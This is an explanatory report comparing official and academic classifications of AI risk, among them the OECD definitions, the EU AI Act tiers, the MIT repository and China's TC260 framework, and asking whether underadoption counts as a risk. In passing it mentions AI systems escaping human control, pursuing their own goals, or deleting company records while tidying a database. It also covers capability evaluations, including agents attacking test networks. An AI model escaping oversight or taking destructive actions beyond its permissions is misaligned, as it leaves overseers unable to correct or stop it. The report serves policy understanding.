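# How governments and commentators categorise AI risks, and whether failing to adopt AI counts as one

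## What official bodies mean by risk, harm and adoption

Governments, international bodies and commentators classify the ways artificial intelligence (AI) can do harm. Much of the literature calls such a classification a taxonomy. Officials use these classifications to decide which dangers a summit discusses, a government institute tests for or a law covers. Most categories cover harm that an AI system does or helps a person do. Some bodies and politicians add a category for the harm of using AI too little or too late.

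Official bodies use the word "risk" in two different senses. A ministry might hear three concerns about AI. A security official fears that a chatbot could help someone build a biological weapon. A welfare official suspects that the software selecting benefit claims for fraud checks picks one ethnic group more often than others. A health official has learned that a hospital reads its scans without an AI tool that would find more cancers. People could suffer badly in all three cases, but whether all three are "AI risks" depends on which sense of the word is used.

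### The bodies

In 2023, the UN Secretary-General appointed a group of experts, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which published its final recommendations in 2024. It proposed a standing scientific panel, and the UN has since created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. That panel published a preliminary report on July 1, 2026, which *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a group of mostly wealthy countries that compares its members' policies and drafts common standards.

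Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence, at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Independent researchers led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio write it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate its advisory panel. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and helps to run the report's secretariat, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards. The European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union (EU), proposed the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and enforces the act's rules for general-purpose models.

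### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between harm, hazard and risk. Harm is the injury or loss. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers can make the case that an advanced AI system is safe, calls a hazard a "potential source of harm". Risk combines the probability that the harm occurs with its severity. *Name it to tame it*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, illustrates the difference between hazard and risk with a chemical plant that could explode. The same hazard poses a greater risk if the plant is in a crowded district, because more people would die.

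In the ministry's first case, the hazard is a model that can give usable instructions for a weapon. The size of the risk depends on how many people would try, how many of them would fail without the model, and how many victims there would be if one succeeded.

Most AI policy documents use the word in this sense. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, and the AI Act defines it in almost the same words (European Commission, *Article 3*). The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), covered only harm "that arises from the development, deployment, or use of AI". That clause would have excluded the hospital case, because the patient is harmed by a tumour and a missed diagnosis, and the hospital used no AI. The 2026 edition dropped the clause, so its definition no longer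 excludes the case. The change is probably editorial rather than a change of policy, since the 2026 edition deals throughout with dangers that come from AI systems.

Nor do the bodies agree on what counts as harm. In safety engineering, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, it has meant physical and environmental damage and, increasingly, some psychological damage. A family that loses its benefits because of a biased fraud check would fit poorly under that heading. The OECD's definitions are broader, and its experts took more than 18 months over them. They call an event an "AI incident" if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four results:

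- injury to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- damage to property, communities or the environment

An "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The biased fraud check is an incident under the third heading once it breaks equality law. A chatbot that explains how to grow a pathogen is a hazard until somebody acts on the explanation. Both definitions start from something an AI system did or could do, and both are deliberately loose. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* leaves each jurisdiction to decide which incidents and hazards to address.

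Scoring probability and severity with numbers can hide large differences between risks. Under the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), teams that buy, build or run AI in public bodies score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. A likelihood of 1 means a chance below 5%, and a likelihood of 5 means a chance above 80%. An impact of 5 is "catastrophic", which for a department includes a loss of more than £1 million or more than 24 hours of downtime. A catastrophe with a chance below 5% (1 × 5) therefore gets the same score as a trivial harm with a chance above 80% (5 × 1). And because impact scores stop at 5, a £2 million overspend gets the same impact score as a pandemic.

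That matters little to a team choosing a chatbot, but it means the ministry could not use these scores to rank its three worries. The tool also uses "catastrophic" more broadly than writers on the most advanced models, who keep the word for something much larger. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* quotes one definition as "large-scale devastation of a specific severity".

### Risk as uncertainty about objectives

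The other official sense of risk comes from management. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published its risk management guidelines, ISO 31000, in February 2018 and has since marked them for revision. ISO's *Risk management* (2018) defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". ERA's *Risk*, a glossary page from the EU's railway agency, reproduces a note to this definition, which describes an effect as any departure from what one expected. The departure can be good, bad or both, and can bring opportunities as well as threats.

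Suppose a hospital expects a scan-reading tool to find 20 extra cancers a year and to send 50 healthy patients for needless biopsies. Under the first definition, an assessor lists the harms, chiefly the biopsies, and asks how likely and how serious they are. An assessor who follows ISO asks how far the results might differ from the forecast, and includes results that are better than expected as well as those that are worse. The tool might find 5 cancers or 40, and it might cause 20 needless biopsies or 200.

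British guidance follows ISO's definition of risk. *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, the UK government's manual for all central departments, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and adds that the event behind it can be "something that is expected which does not happen". Government guidance on project delivery adds that risks can be positive or negative, and the government's AI toolkit describes a risk as a potential future event that affects objectives. The toolkit also treats fear of unknown risks as a barrier to using new technology, and lists "innovation stagnation" among the impacts a team might record.

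The UK government's Orange Book limits this breadth by warning officials not to state a risk as merely the opposite of an objective. A department that aims to introduce an AI assistant, for example, cannot just list "failure to introduce the assistant" as a risk. It has to name a cause, an event and a consequence. In one of the manual's own examples, poor management of a supplier leads to a failure to plan for that supplier's collapse, which leads to a breakdown in service. Anyone who wants to call low use of AI a risk in the ISO sense has to identify its cause, event and consequence in the same way.

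NIST uses both senses. Its AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide for organisations, which the agency is now revising. The framework's section on definitions, *Framing Risk* (2023), describes risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. Citing ISO 31000, it adds that the consequences of AI systems can be positive, negative or both. For negative impacts, it describes risk in terms of the likelihood and magnitude of harm. Most of what follows concerns negative impacts. If a system presents an unacceptable level of risk, NIST advises that its developers and users should safely stop until they can manage the risk.

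An assessor who counts only harm may reject a tool that prevents far more injury than it causes, because the injuries it prevents are not counted. If the assessor instead counts effects on objectives, the result depends on which objectives were chosen. For a welfare office whose only goal is faster processing, a biased fraud check counts as a risk only if it slows the office down. NIST guards against this by listing who can suffer harm, including individuals, communities, society and the planet. The British toolkit does so with a long set of questions about equality, human rights and data protection law.

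### Which AI, and what counts as using it

General-purpose AI means models and systems that can do many kinds of task, whereas narrow AI does one task or a few similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. Distinguishing the two takes some judgement. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, as general-purpose, arguing that researchers can adapt it to a variety of tasks.

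Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model can leave the category when more capable ones appear, without becoming any safer. If a developer has published a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can keep a copy, and the developer cannot recall it.

The chatbot is the only one of the ministry's three worries that is likely to involve frontier AI. Software that flags benefit claims and software that reads scans are usually narrow systems, so a body that studies only general-purpose AI will leave both out, even if it considers bias and cancer serious problems.

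Adoption is the use of AI by people, firms and public bodies in their work. It differs from deployment, which means putting a system into operation and making it available. A developer can deploy a chatbot worldwide in an afternoon, but adoption takes longer and spreads unevenly. Bengio and colleagues estimated, from evidence up to late 2025, that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. In some countries more than half the population used AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%. These figures are little guide to how heavily people use AI, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a week counts as a weekly user, just as a radiologist who works with AI all day does.

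Underadoption means using AI less, or later, than would be best on balance, so low adoption alone does not show it. Showing it means comparing what people gain and lose by using AI with what they gain and lose by going without. Economists call one side of that comparison the opportunity cost of waiting, meaning the value of the best alternative that waiting rules out. A hospital that puts off the scan-reading tool for a year misses the cancers that the tool would have caught in that year. But it also avoids a year of needless biopsies, can spend the money on something else, and can learn from the mistakes of hospitals that went first.

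The glossary of the 2026 safety report has no entry for opportunity cost, but it does define a related idea about harm. Marginal risk is the amount by which releasing a model raises danger above what existing models and other technologies already pose. This is the figure that matters for the security official, since a determined person can already consult textbooks and search engines. NIST similarly says that judging systems that assist or replace people requires a measure of how well humans do the same job. Such a baseline is hard to set because AI systems perform tasks differently from people. For the fraud check, the fair comparison is with the caseworkers who chose claims before the software arrived, and who may have had biases of their own.

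### Why the categories have consequences

Official bodies tend not to study the risks they leave out of their categories. The 2025 safety report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, because evidence is thinnest there and a careful review is most useful. They left the wider concerns to other assessments, including that of the UN's scientific panel. A minister who reads only the 2026 edition will therefore find a section on biological weapons but none on discrimination.

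The EU AI Act sorts uses of AI into four tiers, which determine the legal duties that apply. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* describes the tiers as running from prohibited to largely unregulated. Spam filters, product suggestions and customer service chatbots face minimal rules or none, according to *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. High-risk systems must meet requirements on data, human oversight and robustness. The Act's first article, as reproduced in the legal database AGORA, lists promoting AI uptake among the law's purposes, alongside protection against harm. But the Act defines risk only in terms of the probability and severity of harm, so the tiers don't account for benefits missed by not using AI.

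How organisations categorise risks also affects where they spend money. NIST advises organisations to prioritise policies and resources according to the level of risk they have assessed. The UK government encourages departments to share their logs of AI risks with two central teams, partly to find out where spending on causes and remedies would help most. A risk that no department has logged is unlikely to receive that spending.

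The sharpest dispute is over which risks to test for. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 technology companies promised to set thresholds above which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) compared the frameworks of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and found that they broadly agree on what to test for: cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, and models that act on their own. They object that this focus on the misuse of advanced capabilities, some of them still futuristic at the time, draws attention away from harm that existing systems cause, such as large-scale discrimination.

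One practical argument for the companies' choice is that a laboratory can measure a model's capabilities far more easily than slow damage to a society. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that capability is often used as an imperfect proxy for risk. Their November 2024 draft defined intolerable risk only through capabilities that malicious users could exploit, but after workshops with outside experts they added discrimination and socioeconomic disruption to the February 2025 version. They left environmental damage off the list but included a footnote saying that it should not be dismissed.

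## How classifications of AI risk are built

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), itself a scheme for auditors, reports that researchers, companies and governments have published dozens of AI risk classifications. These differ mostly because they sort risks by different things. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) found that many schemes cover the area a risk belongs to, who or what causes it, and who it harms. Lawmakers and standards bodies also sort risks by what a system is for and by which part of the technology is at fault.

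Two cases show how much the choice matters. In the first, an employer buys software that ranks job applicants. The software learned from records of past hiring in which most of the people hired were young, and it now rejects older applicants without anyone noticing. In the second, a criminal writes malware (software that damages or breaks into computers) with help from a general-purpose model, then uses the malware to lock a company's files for ransom.

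### By cause

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI by how the harm comes about:

- **Malicious use:** people deliberately use AI to do harm. The 2026 edition of their report covers fraud and other crimes that use AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- **Malfunctions:** an AI system fails or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways. This covers unreliable systems and loss of control, in which nobody can direct or stop a system any longer.
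- **Systemic risks:** harm results from the widespread use of highly capable AI across society and the economy. The examples are effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices.

The malware is malicious use. The hiring tool looks like a malfunction, because nobody meant it to reject older people. But if the employer had asked for software that screens out everyone over 50, the same rejections would count as malicious use. If most large employers screened applicants with one general-purpose model, older people might be shut out of whole occupations, which would be a systemic risk. The right category depends on what the employer wanted and what other employers do, so testing the software cannot settle it.

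Sorting risks by cause is useful because different causes call for different remedies. For intentional harm, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) recommends identity checks on customers, detection of malicious users and tighter security around models. For unintentional harm, it recommends clearer accountability and investigations into why incidents happened. Identity checks on an employer would not help job applicants unintentionally harmed by its hiring model. Investigating why a model failed would do little to help the victim of malware created with it, since the model did what its user wanted.

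François and colleagues compare a system built for harm to a weapon and a general-purpose system to a hammer, which people can misuse on purpose or through carelessness. They also consider how capable the user is, because the user's intent may be hard to discern and may change.

Bengio and colleagues write that their three categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and their own chapter shows this. They discuss manipulation under malicious use, but part of that discussion concerns companion apps that developers optimised for engagement. These apps can make users psychologically dependent even though nobody intended to harm them. The hiring tool does fit the scheme, but the 2026 edition leaves out bias.

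### By use and severity

The EU AI Act's four tiers rank systems by what people use them for and how much harm that use could do. Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*, give examples for each tier:

| Tier | Examples | What the Act does |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring, manipulation of vulnerable people | Bans the use |
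| High risk | Medical diagnostics, biometric identification, critical infrastructure, hiring, credit | Requires risk management, documentation, human oversight and an assessment before sale |
| Limited risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Requires openness about the use of AI |
| Minimal or no risk | Spam filters, AI in video games | Imposes few duties or none |

A supplier can usually find its product's risk tier under the EU AI Act by looking up the product's purpose. Hiring appears in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, so software that ranks applicants is high-risk whether or not it treats older people fairly. Its supplier must maintain a documented risk management system for as long as the product is in use. The product must also pass an assessment before sale, and the data quality check is probably the part most likely to reveal that the software was trained on data from a mostly young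 workforce.

These duties apply before anyone has lost a job offer, which is the main advantage of sorting by use. The disadvantage is that the supplier of a fair hiring tool has to meet the same requirements as the supplier of a biased one, because lawmakers set the tier for hiring software in general.

The tiers work much less well when a criminal uses a chatbot to write malware. Chatbots are not sold for that purpose, so this use does not determine the chatbot's tier. The chatbot falls under limited risk, and its provider must make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system. This does not prevent the misuse, because the criminal already knows. The duty to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse applies to suppliers of high-risk systems, the tier above.

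### By who could be hurt

Some schemes first identify who or what could be harmed, then look for the cause. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI grouped risks by who or what is vulnerable: individuals, politics and society, the economy, and the environment. It declined to list every risk, arguing that AI and its uses change too quickly for any list to stay complete.

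The body had reason to consider where people live, because a list of risks compiled by a few rich countries could easily miss what matters elsewhere. It examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration and the OECD's AI principles. Seven countries were parties to all of them, and 118 countries, mostly in the global South, were parties to none.

In this scheme, the hiring tool harms both individual applicants, who lose work, and older people as a group, who lose standing in society. Both harms can be identified without asking whether the employer intended them. The malware's category depends on what it attacks. An attack on a bank belongs under the economy, an attack on an election office under politics and society, and an attack that wipes someone's medical records under individuals. This helps a government decide who needs support after an attack,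 but it is less useful for prevention, because much the same measures stop the malware in all three cases.

A scheme based on vulnerability can also include harm from using AI too little. The advisory body's summary describes "missed uses", meaning benefits of AI that people fail to take up or share, and then discusses the "other risks" of AI. The word "other" implies that missed uses are a risk too. A scheme that starts from harm to the patient can count a cancer missed because a hospital had no AI tool as well as one missed by a faulty tool, but a scheme based on causes has no obvious place for harm from lacking a tool.

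### By cause and harm at once

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database of risks that its team extracted from other people's classifications. The first version, in August 2024, held about 770 categories of risk from 43 documents. The fourth version, announced in the repository's *Repository Update* (December 2025), held more than 1,700 risks from 74 documents.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) labels every risk under two schemes, one for causes and one for areas of harm. The team had hoped to use a single scheme, but some of their sources named broad causes, such as "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake", while others named narrower hazards, such as "Noisy Training Data". They could not fit either kind of category into the other, so they built a separate scheme for each.

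The researchers started each scheme with the existing classification that fitted best and tried to place every risk in it. When a risk didn't fit, they changed the categories and tried again, until every risk in the database fitted. They recorded each risk as its source presented it, without interpretation.

The scheme for causes has three parts:

- **Entity:** whether a decision or action by a human or by an AI system causes the harm
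- **Intent:** whether the harm is an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal
- **Timing:** whether it arises before or after deployment

Each part also has an "other" label for sources that are ambiguous or silent. The scheme for harms has seven domains, which the MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* divides into 24 subdomains:

| Domain | Examples of subdomains |
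|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; exposure to toxic content |
| Privacy and security | Leaks of sensitive information; attacks on AI systems |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information |
| Malicious actors | Fraud and scams; cyberattacks and weapons |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | Inequality and worse jobs; governance failure; environmental harm |
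| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; lack of robustness; AI welfare and rights |

The malware is a risk that a human causes intentionally after deployment, and it belongs with cyberattacks and weapons. The hiring tool's harm is unintentional and falls under unfair discrimination. Its timing is debatable because the rejections happen after deployment, but the flaw arose earlier, when the software learned from the old records. Neither label creates legal duties, but an auditor of hiring software can filter the database for unintentional discrimination and read how dozens of other documents have described it.

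The labels also show that writers on AI risk often leave intent unclear. In the March 2025 version, with 1,612 risks from 65 documents, Slattery and colleagues attributed 41% of risks to AI systems and 39% to humans. They labelled 34% intentional and 35% unintentional. The sources did not make the intent clear for the remaining 31%, so anyone sorting those entries into malicious use and malfunction would have to guess.

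A single document mentions, on average, 8 of the database's 24 subdomains, and the broadest mentions 19. Problems of AI system safety account for 26% of entries and misinformation for 4%, but these shares are a poor measure of danger. The Eticas paper notes that the repository keeps its sources' different vocabularies, so equivalent risks from different documents appear as separate entries. A risk that 20 documents repeat in slightly different words therefore counts 20 times. It makes more sense to measure importance by asking people, as Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did with 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

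The Eticas paper also calls the repository "a map of the territory, not a tool for traversing it". That seems right, but other researchers have begun using it to classify incidents. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents in the news, gives each incident one of the EU's four risk levels, one cause (a combination of entity, intent and timing) and one or more MIT domains. It drops the "other" labels, which leaves eight possible causes (2 × 2 × 2). This makes the data tidier, but somebody has to decide whether the harm was intentional even when the news report doesn't make it clear.

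None of the 24 subdomains covers harm from not using AI. The closest, on power and the unfair distribution of benefits, concerns benefits that a few people keep to themselves, whereas when AI goes unused, nobody may benefit. The OECD, by contrast, includes inaction among its five risks of AI in government.

### By origin in the technology or its application

China's main official classification sorts AI risks by where they originate. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has three classes: risks inherent in AI, risks in its application, and secondary risks that follow from its use. The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a standards body, released this third version on September 14, 2026. It drafted the framework with state research institutes and companies under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, as Xinhua reported in *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

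The first version, from 2024, had only the first two classes. According to Chin, it divided inherent risks into those from models and algorithms, from data and from AI systems. It divided application risks into those to cyberspace, the real world, people's thinking and ethics. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, version 2.0 followed in September 2025 with a finer classification and principles for grading risks. Grading adds information about the size of a risk, which can't be inferred from its origin.

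Under this approach, the hiring case involves three kinds of risk. The skewed records are an inherent risk because they are a fault in the data. The employer's decision to let the software reject people without human review is an application risk. If the practice spread and pushed older people out of work, that would be a secondary risk. The malware is mainly a risk to cyberspace from the application of AI, but the weakness that let the criminal get around the model's safeguards is inherent.

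Splitting a case like this shows who should act. TC260's chapter on technical countermeasures has the same three parts as its classification, and the guidelines after it have separate sections for developers, those who build and deploy applications, those who run them and those who use them. The developer of the hiring software can look up what to do about data, and the employer can look up how to run the system. However, an incident split this way has no single category, which makes incidents harder to count.

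The third version also has an appendix on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with limited human supervision. In the preface, TC260 describes a shift from AI that answers questions to AI that performs tasks, and warns that risks in cyberspace are spreading into the physical world. The China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) also emphasised agents. Agents make the distinction between technology and application harder to draw, because they choose some of their own steps. If an agent deletes a company's records while tidying a database, the fault could lie in the model or in the permissions the company gave the agent.

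The framework may influence binding rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that it could serve as a technical reference and a foundation for later policy, partly because leading research laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei had contributed to it. A later draft standard on classifying AI applications supports that judgement, as China Briefing found that the draft's categories mirror those of version 2.0, including physical safety, influence on people's thinking and ethical harm.

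Not all Chinese schemes sort risks by origin. A 2025 framework from the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, included in the MIT AI Risk Repository, sorts them into misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. These categories are nearly the same as those of Bengio and colleagues, except that loss of control is separate from other malfunctions.

### An attempt at a common vocabulary

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, a 2024 paper by researchers from Stanford, Virginia Tech and other institutions, examines how far governments and companies address the same AI risks. The researchers read eight government policies from the EU, the US and China, and 16 policies from nine AI companies, line by line. They listed every risk they found and merged those that differed only in wording. For example, OpenAI prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a professional,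 while Google prohibited the unlicensed practice of any profession. The researchers treated these as largely the same risk.

"AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)" groups 314 specific risks into 45 categories, then 16, and finally 4: system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights risks. Malware comes under security, in the first group. A hiring tool that rejects people because of their age fits "automated decision making", also in the first group, although it could equally be classed as a legal rights risk.

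The companies agreed most about security. Each of the main security categories appeared in more than 10 of the 13 sets of company policies, but the unsafe operation of autonomous systems appeared in only 6. Government documents tended to name broad social risks and often lacked detail on narrower ones, such as a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

Companies' lists also reflected where they did business. DeepSeek, the only one of the nine to offer services in the EU, the US and China, covered the most categories. A longer list is not necessarily better, because, as the researchers point out, some categories in policies written for the Chinese market, such as "subverting state power" and "undermining national unity", amount to censorship.

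Hiring is one area where US and EU rules overlapped. Irigoyen and colleagues describe a US memorandum that required federal agencies to assess AI systems for employment decisions before using them, much as the EU's AI Act requires of suppliers. China's 2023 rules on generative AI instead focused on services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, requiring security evaluations of them.

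The comparison is now mainly of historical interest. It predates the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and President Trump rescinded the main US executive order on AI in January 2025. The researchers left out the frameworks in which companies set limits on dangerous capabilities, because they wanted to compare legal prohibitions. Their results therefore show what companies forbade their customers to do, which is narrower than what the companies feared their models might make possible.

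*AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) used the categories to build a safety test for models, and the Eticas paper singles this out as a rare step from listing risks to measuring them. A government could use such a test to check whether a model helps with malware. The hiring tool is harder to test this way because its bias shows only in the pattern of its decisions about many applicants.

### Where the sorting breaks down

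Help with a biological weapon fits two of the MIT subdomains. One covers people who use AI for cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. The other covers AI systems with dangerous capabilities, including weapons development. Malware also fits both, since both definitions include cyberattacks.

Chin's analysis suggests why this happens. It traces each risk from a hazard to an event to a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a capable model, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. MIT's subdomain on dangerous capabilities describes the start of that chain, and its subdomain on attacks and weapons describes what people do later in it. The overlap is harmless for a reader who searches both, but it distorts counts. In the 2025 figures, only 25% of documents mentioned the subdomain on dangerous capabilities, which on its own would suggest that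 most writers ignore weapons, but 57% mentioned the one on attacks and weapons.

"Systemic risk" causes more confusion, because two influential documents give it different meanings. For Bengio and colleagues it is harm that results from widespread deployment, such as job losses. In the EU Act it refers to risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. The EU's code of practice, as Chin reports, lists four such risks:

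- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation

The safety report by Bengio and colleagues discusses all four of the EU's systemic risks, but under malicious use and malfunctions. If a criminal's malware shut down hospitals across a continent, an EU official could call it a systemic risk, while the safety report would class it as malicious use. Mass unemployment is a systemic risk in the report but is not among the EU's four. Uuk and colleagues use the term more broadly still. Their scheme, as summarised by Irigoyen and colleagues, has 13 kinds of systemic risk, ranging from warfare to discrimination and harm to non-humans. Two governments could therefore agree to prioritise systemic risks while meaning almost entirely different risks by the term.

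Classifying AI risks by use is difficult when a model has no fixed use. The same model can write a birthday poem, rank job applicants and draft malware. If a recruiter pastes CVs into a general-purpose chatbot, the use is hiring, but the company that built the chatbot did not sell it for hiring. The EU partly addressed this by adding separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which apply whatever people use them for. The AI Act therefore classifies both uses and models, and a single product can fall under both classifications.

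Because risk categories overlap, Chin describes each risk along seven dimensions instead of assigning it to a single category. The dimensions include intent, the entity that causes the harm, and whether the AI system succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful. They also include whether one agent or several are involved, whether the harm arises directly or through feedback loops, whether it spreads to outsiders, and whether it is an initial effect or a knock-on effect.

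Whether the system succeeds or fails at its task separates the two cases especially well. The hiring tool fails to find good applicants, so a better tool would do less harm. The model that writes malware does what its user asked, so a more capable model would do more harm unless its developer also improved the safeguards.

Dimensions still leave room for dispute. Chin describes the harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as largely confined to those directly involved, but these weapons can kill thousands of bystanders. Dimensions also suit analysts better than lawmakers. A company needs to know whether a particular duty applies to its product, and it cannot work that out from seven separate descriptions until somebody decides which combinations trigger the duty. Raman and colleagues accept overlap between categories for a similar reason. Their proposals for limits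 on intolerable risk keep a plain list of eight categories, though they note that using a highly autonomous model to help with a cyberattack would fall under two of them.

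## Biological, cyber and loss-of-control threats from frontier models

Almost every scheme for categorising the risks of frontier models includes three of the eight categories listed by Raman and colleagues: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and models that escape human control. According to Chin, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, treats these as the areas of current consensus.

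### What the three threats have in common

Officials attach biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks to the frontier model itself because its capabilities are present whatever the customer bought it for. A vaccine laboratory may pay for the same knowledge of virology that a terrorist wants. A biased hiring tool, by contrast, does its harm in one use, so a government can deal with it by regulating hiring. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, explicitly ties systemic risk to a model's capabilities. Under its text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to "high-impact capabilities", has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

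The harm could also be very large and arrive quickly. Under the code, a risk is more likely to belong in this category if the harm may outpace any response, set off further harm or prove impossible to reverse, or if a handful of people may be able to cause it. Discrimination in hiring can also hurt a great many people, but it usually builds up over years, so a regulator has time to notice and step in, which may not be the case with an engineered pathogen.

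Finally, a developer can test for these risks before releasing a model by giving it questions and tasks and scoring the results. Nobody can test for mass unemployment this way. Under the code, companies should run lighter tests at set points during development and a full risk assessment before they put the model on the market. Testers should also draw out the model's best performance, because a half-hearted test would make a dangerous model look safe. These tests measure capability, the first link in Chin's chain from hazard to event to consequence. Judging whether anyone would use the capability, and whether they would succeed, requires other evidence.

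### Biological and chemical weapons

A model could help someone who wants to make a weapon but lacks the skill. Bengio and colleagues describe models that give detailed laboratory instructions, troubleshoot procedures and supply some of the practical knowledge that scientists usually learn only in the lab. The person must still obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures by hand. Some experts think these barriers remain serious for novices. It is therefore useful to ask how much further someone gets with the model than without it, which researchers call uplift.

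A model's knowledge is easier to test than its effect on what people can do. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, outperformed 94% of domain experts at solving problems with virology laboratory procedures. To measure the effect on people, researchers run uplift studies, in which they give one group a model and another group only the internet, then compare how well they do. Work on a real weapon could break national laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, so the participants do something similar but harmless, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

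The results have shifted as the models have improved. Earlier uplift studies found little or no effect, and their findings were generally not statistically significant. A more recent study found that models without safeguards gave substantially more help than the internet alone. The later result deserves more weight because the earlier studies had few participants and tested models that an attacker would not choose today. But the later study used harmless stand-in tasks, and Bengio and colleagues want larger studies to confirm its result. Their evidence ends in December 2025, so the systems they describe are now well behind the frontier.

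In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with extra protections against helping with such weapons, without waiting to be certain that the models needed them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the company's danger threshold, but it could not rule this out. OpenAI likewise called its own step precautionary. Both companies in effect required evidence that a model was safe before they would release it without the extra protections. That is sensible when a mistake could kill thousands, but it means that heightened safeguards do not necessarily indicate a dangerous model.

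Specialised biological tools, which researchers train on biological data to predict or design molecules, get much less of this care. Bengio and colleagues cite one study that rated 23% of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, so about one in seven of the best-performing tools were both. Another study found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. These tools used to require expertise, which offered some protection. General-purpose agents can now operate them for a user who types in plain English, so testing a chatbot on its own may understate what a person could do with it.

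It is still unclear whether AI mainly helps novices, which would increase the number of possible attackers, or experts, who would remain few but work faster. Screening orders for synthetic DNA helps in both cases because it stops attackers from getting materials, whichever model advised them. Models have been tested less for chemical weapons risks than for biological ones, and developers withhold some results in both fields because publishing them could be dangerous. Outsiders therefore often cannot check how close a model came to the threshold for dangerous capability.

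### Cyberattacks

In a cyberattack, the attacker finds a weakness in some software, writes code to exploit it, and then steals, damages or locks what is on the system. None of this needs a laboratory, and AI can help at several of the steps. Software that works against one target can also be copied and used against thousands at almost no cost. The same skills let defenders find and repair weaknesses first, so some people argue for adopting AI faster in cyber defence. Bengio and colleagues were unsure whether attackers or defenders would gain more, and warned that broad restrictions could slow the defenders down.

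Evaluators typically test a model by placing an agent in an isolated environment, giving it software or a network to attack and recording how far it gets. In one competition, an agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Bengio and colleagues nevertheless concluded in February 2026 that fully autonomous attacks remained limited. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* describes agents issuing irrelevant commands, losing track of what they had already done and failing to recover from simple errors.

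On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as its most capable model yet for cybersecurity. It tightly limited access because the model could be misused, and on the same day it announced a security initiative called Project Glasswing. VPN Central's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic's restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment* reports, citing Bloomberg, that a small group of outsiders gained access on the day of the announcement and that Anthropic was investigating.

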